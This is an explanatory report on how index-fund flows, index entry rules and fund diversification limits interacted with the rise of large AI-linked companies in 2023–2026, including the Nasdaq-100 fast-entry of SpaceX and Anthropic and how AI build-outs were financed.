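Research covering 2023 and 2024 points to a force in the opposite direction. Pastor, Sikorskaya and Wang showed that funds near the US tax limits on large positions trim their biggest holdings. NBER's *Regulatory Limits on the Concentration of Mutual Fund Portfolios* (2026) summarizes their work on 4,745 US share funds. It reports that in 2023 and 2024, stocks that constrained funds held as large positions beat other stocks by 2.3% over the following six months, after adjusting for common sources of risk.

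Pastor and colleagues interpret this as a sign that some of the largest firms were temporarily too cheap, because the limits kept optimistic managers from buying as much as they wanted. The high returns could also have come from AI companies' profits repeatedly beating investors' expectations. If Pastor and colleagues are right, funds with no room to hold more of the largest firms sold some of the shares that index funds were buying, which would have weakened the effect of index money on prices.

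### How much of the 2023–2025 rise could flows explain?

The top ten companies made up roughly 25% of the S&P 500 at the end of 2022 and 40.7% at the end of 2025, a rise of about 16 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues' coefficient for the top ten gives a rough estimate of how much of this came from flows into index funds:

extra return of the top ten = (flow ÷ 0.09%) × 0.687%

The flow for those three years is an assumption, and three values cover the plausible range.

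The low case is 0.6% of the index's value, which is twelve quarters at the 1996–2020 average of 0.05% a quarter. The high case, 2.4%, is three years at 0.8 points a year. According to the Investment Company Institute, index funds of all kinds gained US market share at that rate in the ten years to 2025, going from 11% to 19%, and the high case assumes that all of this money went into S&P 500 funds. The $600 billion or more that The Star reported going into passive equity ETFs in 2025 is also around 0.8% of a US market worth $70 trillion to $80 trillion. The middle case, 1.2%, assumes that half of the money in the high case went into S&P 500 funds, which is near the low end of their share in Jiang and colleagues' data.

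To find the effect on concentration, divide the top ten's final weight by one plus the extra return, and subtract the result from 40.7%.

| Assumed three-year flow | Extra return of the top ten | Points added to the top-ten share | Part of the 16-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 4.6% | 1.8 | 11% |
| 1.2% | 9.2% | 3.4 | 21% |
| 2.4% | 18.3% | 6.3 | 39% |

Jiang and colleagues also measured the link between flows and concentration directly. When flows were one standard deviation above average, the top ten's combined weight rose by about 0.9%, for example from 30% to 30.27%. With that figure instead, the three cases come to 2.4, 4.6 and 8.8 points.

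The coefficient is uncertain. In the middle case, its 95% margin of error alone gives a range from less than one point to almost six. The estimate is too high if strong returns attracted some of the flows, or if part of the price effect later reversed. It could be too low because the largest firms of 2023–2025 were larger relative to the market than in most of the earlier period, and in the model the effect is stronger for larger firms.

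Valuations help narrow the range, since any direct effect of flows should appear there and not in profits. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's figures imply that AI stocks' valuations rose only about 8% relative to those of the rest of the S&P 500 after November 2022. The middle case would account for all of that gain. If the high case is right, AI stocks' valuations would have fallen relative to other stocks' without index money. That is possible, and the AI stocks are not exactly the top ten, but the comparison makes the high case less likely.

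Flows into index funds probably explain between a tenth and a quarter of the rise in concentration from 2023 to 2025. Faster profit growth at the largest companies explains much more of it.

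## Who sets the rules for entering an index and for capping a firm's weight

In 2026 several AI companies were preparing to list at values that would put them among the largest in the US, while selling only a small part of their shares. Index providers had to decide how soon index funds would buy them. S&P Dow Jones Indices kept its entry rules for the S&P 500. Nasdaq rewrote the rules of the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies listed on its own stock exchange. As a result, Nasdaq-100 funds had to buy SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, within a month of its listing in June 2026. Under S&P's rules, S&P 500 funds cannot buy it before June 2027.

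| | S&P 500 | S&P's total-market indices | Nasdaq-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a very large new listing | 12 months | About a week | 15 trading days |
| Profit test | Yes | No | No |
| Minimum float | 10% of shares | 10% of shares, or a large enough float in dollars | None |
| Value that sets the weight | Free float | Free float | Listed shares, up to three times free float |
| Final choice of members | Committee | Rule | Rule |

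### S&P keeps its rules for the S&P 500

In April 2026, S&P Dow Jones Indices proposed exceptions for any company at least as large as the 100th largest in the US market, a threshold of $112 billion at the end of 2025. Such companies would no longer have needed a float of at least 10%, or a profit in both the latest quarter and the latest four quarters combined. S&P also proposed to cut the waiting period for all new listings from 12 months to six. Its committee would still have chosen which eligible companies to add.

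On 4 June, S&P Dow Jones Indices rejected all three changes for the S&P 500. It decided that size alone should not excuse a company from the tests and that the index covered enough of the market without the exceptions. It acknowledged that strict rules can make an index less representative.

The record supports S&P's claim about coverage, at least through 2025. In its consultation, S&P counted the companies above the size threshold that were outside the S&P 500 at each year-end since 2004. There were never more than six, and there were none at the end of 2025, but that changed with the listings of 2026.

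Delaying a firm's entry can also hurt index fund investors. Tesla listed in 2010 but did not enter the S&P 500 until December 2020, after it had met the profit test. By then its shares cost about 200 times their offer price, adjusted for a share split. S&P 500 funds missed that rise, although the same rules also kept them out of many young companies that failed.

S&P eased the float rule for its total-market indices, which aim to cover every share an investor could buy. A company with a float below 10% can now enter if that float is worth at least a tenth of the 100th largest company's market cap, which would have been about $11 billion at the end of 2025. A $1 trillion company with a 6% float would pass this test because its tradable shares are worth $60 billion. S&P can assess it at the close of its first trading day and add it with five business days' notice. The change took effect on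 8 June, four days before SpaceX listed.

### Nasdaq speeds up entry

Nasdaq (2026) held its consultation in February and announced the result on 30 March, with most of the new rules starting on 1 May. Previously, a new company had to trade for at least three full months and could then join only at the annual reshuffle or as a replacement for a departing member.

The fast-entry rule in Nasdaq's methodology follows a timetable:

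- After the seventh trading day, Nasdaq ranks the company by its full market cap, including any unlisted shares. The company must rank among the top 40 members of the index.
- After the tenth trading day, Nasdaq announces the addition.
- After the fifteenth trading day, the company normally joins. No other company has to leave, so the index can temporarily have more than 100 members.

Nasdaq also dropped its 10% minimum float. In a Q&A, Nasdaq argues that firms now stay private for longer and are larger and more mature when they list. An index meant to hold the 100 largest companies would misrepresent the market if it left out one of the biggest for months. Waiting periods were meant to keep out small, little-known firms until investors had settled on a price. Nasdaq expects investors to settle on a price sooner for a famous company because its shares will trade heavily.

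According to Nasdaq's summary of the responses, asset managers and index fund managers mostly supported fast entry. Some wanted a longer wait, and others wanted entry within five to ten days. Several individual investors objected, in nearly identical wording, that faster entry would leave less time to work out a fair price and could send savings into unproven or overvalued companies.

### The case against faster entry

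*S&P Dow Jones Indices Consultation on Treatment of MegaCap Companies* (2026) states the objections most fully, in relation to S&P's rejected proposals. It comes from Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Its main argument is about lock-ups, which stop founders, employees and early investors from selling for a period after a listing, usually six months. If index funds bought at six months, they would be buying just as insiders became free to sell. Insiders could then sell at a price raised by index demand, and savers would bear any later fall. A 12-month wait lets the market absorb the insiders' shares first.

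The group also argued that a small float makes prices volatile, because a modest order is large relative to the shares available. Without a profit test, index funds would create demand for companies that may never make money. The group urged pension plan trustees, who have a legal duty of prudence, to reconsider their index funds if S&P went ahead.

The group also challenged the legal position of index providers. US law exempts publishers of regular, general financial publications from the duties of an investment adviser. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asked for comment on whether index providers might count as advisers. The group argued that a rule change prompted by a few expected listings, and due to start days before one of them, looks less like regular publishing and more like promoting particular shares.

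How much savers could lose depends on the index. By S&P's estimates for March 2026, a $1 trillion company with a 6% float would make up about 0.11% of the S&P 500. If its price halved, a saver with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund would lose about $5. In the Nasdaq-100, the same company would make up about 1%, and the loss would be about $50. The objections are therefore stronger against Nasdaq's rules, under which index funds also buy the stock long before most lock-ups end.

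### Nasdaq's interest in winning listings

Companies pay exchanges to list their shares, and Nasdaq competes with the New York Stock Exchange for these listings. Only companies with their primary listing on Nasdaq can join the Nasdaq-100, so a quick route into the index makes the exchange more attractive. According to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), some companies have moved their listings to get into the index. Parekh (2026) says in *AI: Feeding the Geese Again* that SpaceX reportedly made early entry to the index a condition of choosing Nasdaq.

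That is a clear conflict of interest, but it does not fully explain the change. FTSE Russell also sped up entry in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). Its Russell 1000 index takes companies from any major US exchange, so it had no listings to win. After the consultation, Nasdaq tightened its original proposal on low-float companies, which reduced what a company like SpaceX could gain from joining. S&P also earns money from indexing, but it does not run a stock exchange.

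### The cap at three times free float

Unlike the S&P 500, the Nasdaq-100 uses the value of all listed shares, whether or not anyone can buy them. For a company with a small float, that could require index funds to buy a large part of the shares in circulation. The new rule limits the value that counts:

value counted = the smaller of (listed market cap) and (3 × free-float value)

Nasdaq illustrates this with a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion that has floated 6% of its shares, worth $60 billion. The company is weighted as if it were worth $180 billion, three times its float, which was about 1% of the index in March 2026. If funds tracking the index have $600 billion, they must buy about $6 billion of the company's shares, which is 0.6% of the company and 10% of its float.

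The table applies other rules to the same company, scaling Nasdaq's figures in proportion.

| Rule | Value counted ($bn) | Approximate weight | Index buying ($bn) | Part of the float |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full listed value, as before June 2024 | 1,000 | 5.6% | 33 | 56% |
| 10% minimum float, June 2024 to April 2026 | Not eligible | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Five times float, Nasdaq's first proposal | 300 | 1.7% | 10 | 17% |
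| Three times float, the rule adopted | 180 | 1.0% | 6 | 10% |
| Free float only | 60 | 0.3% | 2 | 3% |

Nasdaq says the cap limits weights rather than increasing them. It does limit them for companies with floats between 10% and a third, which used to count at full listed value. Under the old rule, if a $1 trillion company had a float of exactly 10%, index funds would have bought about $33 billion of its shares, which is a third of the float. But for a company of that size with a 6% float, the new rules raise index fund buying from nothing to $6 billion.

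Funds tracking a float-weighted index own the same fraction of every company's float, but the cap also changes this. In this example, Nasdaq-100 trackers own about 3% of the float of a company whose shares all trade freely, and 10% of the newcomer's float. If buying 1% of any company's float moves its price by the same amount, joining the index moves the low-float company's price about three times as far as the other's.

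Index demand then grows as insiders sell. Nasdaq updates each company's float every quarter, and gives the example of a float that rises from 500 million shares to 750 million. If trackers hold 10% of the float, they must increase their holdings from 50 million shares to 75 million. They buy only a tenth of the newly released shares, so other investors have to buy the rest. Nasdaq counts locked-up shares only after they are released. S&P's committee can add such shares to its indices in stages to soften the effect on the market.

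### SpaceX and Anthropic enter the index

SpaceX began trading on 12 June 2026 and joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July. With two public holidays in between, its fifteenth trading day was 6 July, so the company entered on the standard timetable.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, listed on 19 November and was due to join the index on 21 December. Its fifteenth trading day was 10 December, but under Nasdaq's rules, an entry may have to move if it falls in the same month as a scheduled review. The outcome depends on whether the company's seventh trading day falls on or before the review's reference date. For Anthropic, both dates were 30 November, so its entry became part of the annual reshuffle. If it had listed one day later, it could not have joined until the last days of December.

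Press reports of how much Anthropic raised vary widely, mainly because the offering grew. *Hedge Funds Are Positioning for an Estimated $19 Billion Index-Inclusion Trade (2026)*, published three days before trading began, described a plan to sell 825 million shares for up to $64.4 billion. Anthropic then priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That comes to $81.3 billion, which is the source of reports of "more than $81 billion". The banks running the sale also had an option to buy another 147 million shares, and Anthropic confirmed at closing that they had bought them all, bringing the total to 1,127 million shares and $93.5 billion. Existing holders sold about 24 million of those shares, so Anthropic itself received about $91.6 billion before expenses. A separate private sale of shares added around $26 billion.

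Reports of the company's value also conflict. MarketWatch gave $1.58 trillion at a price of $121.04, which implies about 13 billion shares. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100*, gave about $2 trillion at the lower price of $111.50, which implies nearly 18 billion. The larger count probably includes employee stock options and other shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. On the smaller count, the shares sold in the offering were about 8.6% of the company, less than the minimum float that Nasdaq had just abolished. (The true float was somewhat larger, because employees could sell some of their shares at once.)

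A saver's exposure to Anthropic depends on which index the fund tracks. At the offer price and March's index values, a $10,000 investment in a Nasdaq-100 fund would include about $156 of Anthropic stock. The same investment in a fund that tracks S&P's total-market index would include about $15 once the company entered that index, and in an S&P 500 fund it would include none.

### Why estimates of index buying differ

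Forecasts of how much Anthropic stock Nasdaq-100 funds would buy ranged from about $4.6 billion (Bloomberg Intelligence, according to Faisal) to more than $12 billion (JPMorgan, according to Parekh). Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cited an estimate of roughly $6 billion, including $4.5 billion from a single fund, the Invesco QQQ.

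The calculation is simple, but its inputs changed quickly:

index buying = money tracking the index × (3 × float shares × price ÷ total value of the index)

Nasdaq's example used $600 billion of money tracking the index, while Inquisitr reported more than $800 billion in December. Between the first plan and the closing, the number of shares on sale rose by more than a third, and the price also rose. The table keeps the index's total value at $18 trillion, the figure implied by Nasdaq's example for March.

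| Shares in float (million) | Price | Tracking money ($bn) | Weight | Index buying ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 825 | $78 | 600 | 1.1% | 6.4 |
| 980 | $83 | 600 | 1.4% | 8.1 |
| 1,127 | $83 | 800 | 1.6% | 12.5 |
| 1,127 | $121 | 800 | 2.3% | 18.2 |

The original plan gives a figure close to $6 billion, and the final offering, combined with an up-to-date figure for the money tracking the index, gives one close to JPMorgan's. Out-of-date inputs could therefore explain most of the gap, though this is a reconstruction, not the forecasters' own explanation. Bloomberg Intelligence's $4.6 billion almost equals the estimate for the Invesco QQQ alone, so it may cover only that fund. The last row is too high if the index's total value has risen since March.

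Business Standard attributes a larger figure of $19 billion to the bank Berenberg. The estimate covers a month of buying by funds that track all the major indices, including those of FTSE Russell, MSCI and Morningstar.

Counting shares is less confusing than counting dollars, because the fraction of the float that trackers must buy does not depend on the company's price. That fraction is three times the tracking money divided by the total value of the index, or 10% to 13% with the figures above. For Anthropic, that is roughly 110 to 150 million shares.

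### Prices around entry

SpaceX's shares rose 50% by their third trading day. *Hedge Funds Are Positioning for an Estimated $19 Billion Index-Inclusion Trade* reports that they fell about 15% in six sessions after the company joined the Nasdaq-100, and attributes the fall to traders who had bought early and then sold to index funds. This fits the idea that index buying temporarily raises a price. However, newly listed shares are volatile, and many fall after a strong start without joining an index.

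Anthropic's first weeks are even harder to interpret. Its shares opened at $111.50, fell to $81.91 by 24 November during the sell-off in AI shares, then rose as technology stocks recovered, closing at $121.04 on 3 December. Parekh says the shares rose 8% that day "on the news" that Anthropic would join the index, but the rise came first, because Nasdaq announces fast entries after the market closes. Traders also had little to learn from the announcement, since Business Standard had worked out the entry date, 21 December, from the published rules before Anthropic listed.

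In the short run, the supply of shares may affect the price more than demand from index funds. Parekh reports that lock-ups on as many as 303 million Anthropic shares were due to end on 15 December, six days before the company joined the index. That is at least twice as many shares as Nasdaq-100 funds needed to buy. If many employees and early investors sold, the price could easily fall even while index funds were buying.

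These two listings cast doubt on Nasdaq's expectation that heavy trading will quickly establish a famous company's price. Anthropic's share price rose by almost half between its fourth and tenth trading days, although the market was unusually unstable then. The two listings are not enough to determine whether fast entry makes savers overpay.

### Legal limits on large holdings

Once a company is in an index, other rules limit its share of a fund. US funds face two sets of these rules, the first of which is in the tax code. A fund can pass its income to savers without paying corporate tax itself if it spreads its investments. At the end of each quarter, no single company may exceed 25% of the fund's assets, and the holdings that each exceed 5% may not total more than half. A fund that fails this test and doesn't correct the problem in time can owe corporate tax on its income, in addition to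 the tax savers pay.

The Investment Company Act of 1940, the main US law on funds, sets a stricter test for any fund that registers as "diversified". Holdings that each exceed 5% of the fund's assets may together make up no more than about a quarter of those assets. Both laws also restrict how much of a company's voting stock a fund can count towards the diversified part of its portfolio.

Neither law forces a fund to sell just because prices have risen. A fund whose large holdings have grown past the limit can keep them, but it breaks the rule if a new purchase causes or worsens the excess. This makes compliance harder for index funds, because they buy more of every company whenever savers add money.

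European law sets separate limits for funds sold to the public under its common rules, known as UCITS. An ordinary fund can put up to 10% of its assets in one company, and holdings that each exceed 5% can total no more than 40%. Legislators relaxed the limit for funds that track a recognised index so that they could follow concentrated markets. These funds can hold up to 20% in one company, or 35% in a single company when exceptional market conditions justify it.

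| Rule | Limit for one company | Limit for large holdings combined |
|---|---|---|
| US tax code | 25% | 50%, counting holdings above 5% |
| US "diversified" fund | No separate limit | About 25%, counting holdings above 5% |
| Ordinary European fund | 10% | 40%, counting holdings above 5% |
| European index fund | 20%, or 35% in exceptional conditions | None |
| Nasdaq-100 | 24% | 48%, counting companies above 4.5% |

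### A breach of the Nasdaq-100's caps, step by step

The S&P 500 has no cap on a company's weight, but the Nasdaq-100 does. If a company's weight exceeds 24%, Nasdaq reduces it to no more than 20%. If the companies above 4.5% together reach 48%, Nasdaq cuts their combined weight to 40%. The 24%, 4.5% and 48% thresholds are each just below a threshold in the US tax code, which gives funds that track the index a margin of safety. Nasdaq checks the weights at every quarterly review, and can call a special rebalance if they breach a limit between reviews.

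Suppose four companies make up 47% of the index and every other company is below 3%. The four then rise by 8.3% while the rest stay flat, which takes the four companies' combined weight to 49%. Nasdaq multiplies each of the four weights by 40 ÷ 49 and raises the others in proportion. The last column shows the trades that funds holding a combined $800 billion would make.

| Company | Weight before | Weight after | Trade ($bn) |
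|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 13.1% | −23.5 |
| B | 14% | 11.4% | −20.6 |
| C | 11% | 9.0% | −16.2 |
| D | 8% | 6.5% | −11.8 |
| All others | 51% | 60% | +72.0 |

The funds sell $72 billion of stock in the four largest companies and use the money to buy stock in the smaller ones. In this case, index funds sell the largest companies because their prices rose, whereas a purely cap-weighted fund would not have traded.

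Nasdaq applies further limits at the annual review in December. If a share class exceeds 15%, Nasdaq cuts it to no more than 14%. If the five largest classes together reach 40%, it cuts their combined weight to 38.5%. In the example, A to D would already take up 40%, so they would shrink again.

In 2023, the first wave of enthusiasm for AI pushed up the share prices of the largest technology companies, and their combined weight passed the 48% limit. On 7 July Nasdaq announced a special rebalance, which took effect on 24 July. It was the third in the index's history, after those of 1998 and 2011. No company joined or left the index, but funds tracking it had to sell part of their holdings in the largest companies and buy more of the others.

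Caps like these affect only a small part of the money that tracks indexes. The $800 billion that tracks the Nasdaq-100 worldwide equals about a twentieth of what US index funds hold in US shares.

### How funds avoid the limits

A fund can avoid the stricter US test, and the limit of about a quarter that comes with it, by registering as "non-diversified". It then has to tell investors that it may put a large part of its assets in a few companies. Many funds that track technology or growth-stock indices do this. A diversified fund normally needs its shareholders' approval to switch.

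In June 2019, the SEC's staff said they would not object if a diversified fund tracking a broad index exceeded the diversification limit because the index had become more concentrated. The fund has to disclose that this could happen, but it does not need a shareholder vote.

The five largest stocks made up 26% of the S&P 500 in April 2026, so S&P 500 funds' holdings above 5% were close to the limit for a diversified fund. Without the staff's position, a further rise in the largest companies could have forced these funds to hold those stocks below their index weight or ask millions of savers to vote.

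Neither registering as non-diversified nor the SEC staff's position exempts a fund from the tax test, but the S&P 500 is well within that test's limits. Nvidia, at nearly 8% in January 2026, would have to triple its weight to reach 25%, and the companies above 5% would have to roughly double their combined weight to reach half the index. The law would therefore allow most of the money in index funds to become much more concentrated in AI-linked firms than the market was by the end of 2026.

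## Whether a higher share price gives a firm more capital

A higher share price helps a company only when it sells shares, pays for something with them or borrows. Most purchases by index funds bring the company no cash. The largest AI companies are also funding most of their spending without selling shares or bonds, so index money has probably added little to what they can spend.

When an index fund buys $1 million of Microsoft shares, the money goes to whoever sold them, perhaps a pension fund or a day trader. Such trades between investors make up the secondary market. A company receives money only in the primary market, where it sells new shares, either when it first lists or in a later offering. About $7 of every $100 that a saver put into an S&P 500 fund in May 2026 bought Alphabet shares, but Alphabet normally received none of it.

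The secondary market still matters to the company because it sets the price at which the company can sell new shares.

### The cost of equity

A company's cost of equity is the return that its shareholders require. If dividends grow at a steady rate, it is:

cost of equity = (next year's dividend ÷ share price) + growth rate of dividends

Suppose a company has a billion shares at $100 each, a dividend of $3 a share next year and dividend growth of 5% a year. Its cost of equity is 8%. Index money then raises the share price to $110 without changing the company's prospects, and the company wants to raise $5 billion for a data centre.

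| | Share price of $100 | Share price of $110 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equity | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| New shares needed | 50.0 million | 45.5 million |
| New shareholders' part of the company | 4.76% | 4.35% |

The company raises $5 billion either way, but at the higher price it sells a smaller stake. If the shares are really worth $100 each, the company is worth $105 billion after the sale, and the new shareholders have paid $5 billion for a stake worth about $4.57 billion. The existing owners gain the difference, about $435 million.

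A lower cost of equity can also change what the company builds. A project that should return 7.8% a year isn't worth financing at 8% but is at 7.7%. For the largest firms, though, the reduction is small. The middle estimate given earlier for the top ten was a price rise of 9%, which lowers the cost of equity by less than 0.1 percentage points for a company with a dividend yield of 1%.

### Paying staff in shares

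Companies also issue shares to their employees, and this is the main way they supply the shares that index funds buy. Sammon and Shim compared quarterly changes in index funds' holdings of each stock with changes in the company's share count. When index funds bought an extra 1% of a company's shares, the company supplied an extra 0.64%. In quarters when index funds were net buyers, the figure was 0.95%. Over a full year it was 1.24%, more than index funds bought, because other large institutions were buying too.

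Share offerings and buybacks accounted for less than 20% of this response, and Sammon and Shim attribute most of the rest to stock pay. Suppose a company owes an engineer $200,000 and pays in shares. It hands over 2,000 shares if the price is $100, or 1,818 if it is $110, and keeps $200,000 in cash either way. If the engineer sells the shares and an index fund eventually buys them, the fund's savers have in effect paid part of the company's wage bill.

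This pattern could arise because index funds have to buy more shares when a company issues them for its own reasons. Sammon and Shim tested for this using fund purchases unrelated to the company. For example, a good year for technology stocks attracts savers to a fund that also holds manufacturers, and the fund then buys more of the manufacturers too. Companies responded at least as strongly to these purchases, supplying about 0.87% for each 1% the funds bought. They were half as responsive when their shares were cheap relative to earnings, which suggests that the price prompts them to supply shares.

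These averages count every stock equally, so they mostly describe companies much smaller than the AI giants. BNN Bloomberg (2024) contrasted the average company, which had been selling shares to meet index demand, with Apple and Meta, known for large buybacks. Klement, in *Who sells to index trackers?*, interprets the same research as showing that US companies issue more shares than they buy back, by value as well as by number. But Sammon and Shim state that companies were net buyers of their own shares in dollar terms over the two decades they studied. Through the secondary market and buybacks, large companies were returning money to investors for most of the period when indexing grew.

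### Buying other companies and borrowing

A company can also pay for an acquisition with its own shares. A $20 billion purchase takes 200 million shares at $100 but only 182 million at $110. In 2000 the internet company AOL agreed to buy Time Warner, a business with several times its revenue, by issuing its own highly priced shares. The higher price helps only if the target's owners accept the shares at their market price. Owners who think the shares are too expensive can ask for more of them or for cash.

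A higher share price has a weaker effect on borrowing. Lenders get their money back before shareholders do, so the market value of the shares cushions them against losses. If a company has $100 billion of debt and shares worth $400 billion, its total value can fall by 80% before it owes more than it is worth. If the shares rise by 10%, its total value can fall by 81.5%, which hardly changes the lender's risk.

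A higher share price would save financially strong companies little on borrowing. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, put the extra yield on investment-grade bonds, which are unlikely to default, at just under 0.8 percentage points in November 2026. Even if a higher share price cut that by a tenth, a company with $25 billion of bonds would save only about $20 million a year.

### How index funds take up new shares

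The most direct route from indexing to a company's bank account is a large share sale. New shares increase the company's weight in the index, and index funds have to buy some of them to keep owning the same fraction of every firm:

index purchase ≈ value of new shares × fraction of each firm that index funds own × (1 − the firm's weight)

The last term appears because the funds have no spare cash. They pay for the new shares by selling a little of everything they own, including the issuer's existing shares.

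In June 2026 Alphabet announced a share sale to pay for AI infrastructure and within two days raised its size from $80 billion to $84.75 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* that it was the largest stock offering in history and included $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Index funds owned about 19% of the US market, and Alphabet made up about 7.2% of the S&P 500. On those figures, index funds would need to buy around $15 billion of the new shares once the indices counted all of them.

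The timing depends on the index provider. Under S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Equity Indices Policies & Practices*, an underwritten public offering normally counts straight away if it is worth at least $150 million and adds at least 5% to the share count. An offering of $1 billion or more qualifies even if it is below 5%. Alphabet was worth more than $4 trillion and its sale was about 2% of the company, so the sale could qualify only through this exception. S&P gives as little as one business day's notice for US stocks. It adds smaller issues, including most shares issued to staff, at the next quarterly update.

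Index funds generally buy shares after the offering, so their money goes to the investors who bought in the offering, not to the company. But those investors can pay more and order more shares when they know that index funds will soon need to buy them.

Meta's plan of October 2026 shows how the form of a sale affects index buying. Meta aimed to raise up to $95 billion, its largest equity raise ever (Almazora, 2026, *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*). The amounts come from Morningstar's *Meta Plans $35 Billion Stock Offering to Power AI Buildout* (2026), and the right-hand column applies S&P's rules.

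| Part of the plan | Amount | When Meta receives cash | When S&P 500 funds have to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares, sold forward | $22.5bn | When it later delivers the new shares | At a quarterly update after delivery |
| Convertible preferred shares | $12.5bn | At the sale | After they convert into ordinary shares |
| Gradual sales on the open market | Up to $60bn | From early 2027 at the soonest | If S&P adds the new class to the index |

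Meta described the first part as an offering with forward sale agreements. In such a deal, banks borrow existing shares and sell them to investors immediately, then pay the company later, when it issues new shares to them. The third part will be a new class of non-voting shares, according to *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026). S&P assesses each listed class separately for float and ease of trading, so S&P 500 funds would not have to buy the new class right away.

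Buybacks reverse the process. When a company buys and cancels its own shares, index funds sell some of their holding and spread the money across other companies. If Alphabet had bought back $85 billion of shares instead of selling them, index funds would have sold about $15 billion. Some evidence suggests that index ownership encourages buybacks. The American Accounting Association's *Passive Investment and Share Repurchases* summarises research finding that companies with more passive owners buy back shares more often and in larger amounts, in many cases just enough to meet analysts' forecasts of earnings per share.

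Of the money Alphabet raised, indexing added only the part that came from a higher share price, not the whole $15 billion of index purchases. Without index funds, other investors would have held that $15 billion and could have bought the same shares, though perhaps at a lower price. If flows into index funds increased Alphabet's price by 5% to 9%, the low and middle estimates for the top ten, the company raised about $4 billion to $7 billion more than it would have by selling the same number of shares without those flows. This assumes that Alphabet would have gone ahead with the sale at the lower price.

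### What pays for the AI build-out

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *Big Tech's $750 Billion AI Debt Binge* (Ehsan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the biggest technology companies would spend about $750 billion that year. Fortune reported in October that the same four companies planned to spend nearly as much.

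Brill lists the bonds that the large data-centre operators had sold in 2026 by the end of November. Amazon had sold $63 billion in dollars and about $36 billion in other currencies, Alphabet $45 billion and about $35 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each. Microsoft had sold none. Leaving out Oracle, a rough account of the four companies' 2026 spending looks like this:

| Source of money in 2026 | Amount ($bn) | Part of $750bn |
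|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 204 | 27% |
| Share sales by Alphabet and Meta | 97 | 13% |
| Profits, existing cash, leases and other sources | 449 | 60% |

The share sales include Alphabet's full $84.75 billion and Meta's preferred shares, but not Meta's forward sale, which may bring in no cash until later. The last row is what remains. The table also counts all the money raised as spending on capital projects, although companies use some bonds to repay old debt. Profits therefore probably cover more of the spending than the table shows.

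Borrowing has grown quickly, but bonds were worth about 27% of the spending. That doesn't support the claim, which Ehsan repeats from the television channel CNBC, that most of the money was coming from the bond market.

The companies relied less on outside money in 2025. Brill reports that the large operators' debt rose by $365 billion after the end of 2024. Subtracting the $229 billion of bonds they sold in 2026, including Oracle's, leaves roughly $140 billion for 2025. Even if the four largest spenders had borrowed all of that, it would have covered only about a third of the $410 billion they spent. Over the same two years or so, the operators' yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation grew by $323 billion, nearly as much as their debt did.

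Leases are harder to count. Investors can set up a separate company that borrows money, builds a data centre and rents it to Meta or Oracle for many years, so the tenant doesn't have to sell any bonds. Brill calls the sums raised this way significant but gives no total. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years. Some of what the separate companies spend may not appear in the $750 billion.

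So index money contributed little to the year's spending. The $4 billion to $7 billion from a higher Alphabet share price is at most 1% of that spending, though savings on stock pay would add something. The contribution could grow. Brill expects the operators' free cash flow, the cash their business generates minus capital spending, to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. While it is negative, they will depend on investors to cover the gap, and their share prices will matter more than when they were buying back shares.

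### Bond indices

Savers also lend to AI companies through bond index funds. Most bond indices weight each company by the market value of its outstanding debt, so a company gains weight by borrowing more. Suppose an index contains two companies with $40 billion of bonds each, and one issues another $40 billion. Its weight rises from 50% to 67%. A fund with $8 billion tracking the index has to buy $1.33 billion of that company's bonds, and without new savings it must sell the same amount of the other's.

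Bond funds are more likely than share funds to give their money directly to the companies they invest in. Companies issue new bonds to replace those that mature, so new issues make up a large part of the market, and index funds often buy them in the initial sale.

AI-related companies had about $1.2 trillion of bonds outstanding in June 2026, according to an FT Chinese article republished by Sina (2026). They had overtaken US banks as the largest group of borrowers in the high-grade market. The total depends on which companies count as AI-related, and it leaves out bonds sold since then. Most new lending still goes to other borrowers. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had sold $158 billion of dollar bonds by late November, less than a tenth of the $1.9 trillion that all US companies sold in the first eight months of the year alone.

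Demand from index funds does not guarantee a firm cheap loans. Thoelcke (2026), in *Who's Really Paying for the AI Boom?*, wrote in October that investors were already repricing AI debt. Brill, whose firm Invesco may own some of these bonds, saw no effect on the broader market by the end of November, but noted that Oracle's borrowing costs had risen relative to the government's. He also described lenders asking for faster repayment, more collateral, and finished buildings rather than construction projects. Active lenders set these terms, and index funds accepted the resulting prices. If rating agencies downgraded a heavy borrower below investment grade, funds tracking an investment-grade index would have to sell its bonds.

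### Fraser Jenkins's charge

The best-known critic of indexing on these grounds is Inigo Fraser Jenkins, a strategist at the investment firm AllianceBernstein. In a 2016 note, *The Silent Road to Serfdom: Why Passive Investing Is Worse Than Marxism*, he argued that central planners at least try to direct capital to where it will be useful, while index funds do not. He also expected indexing to make stocks move together, which would make the market less effective at distinguishing good companies from bad ones.

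He repeated the criticism in December 2025 in AllianceBernstein's *The Dystopian Symbiosis* (2025), a fictional conversation between three investors. A strategist named Salviati argues that giant technology platforms stifle competition and that index funds do nothing to correct this, because they put the most money into companies that have already succeeded. Salviati also argues that the platforms' dominance and the growth of index investing sustain each other, and that AI could strengthen companies further against governments and workers.

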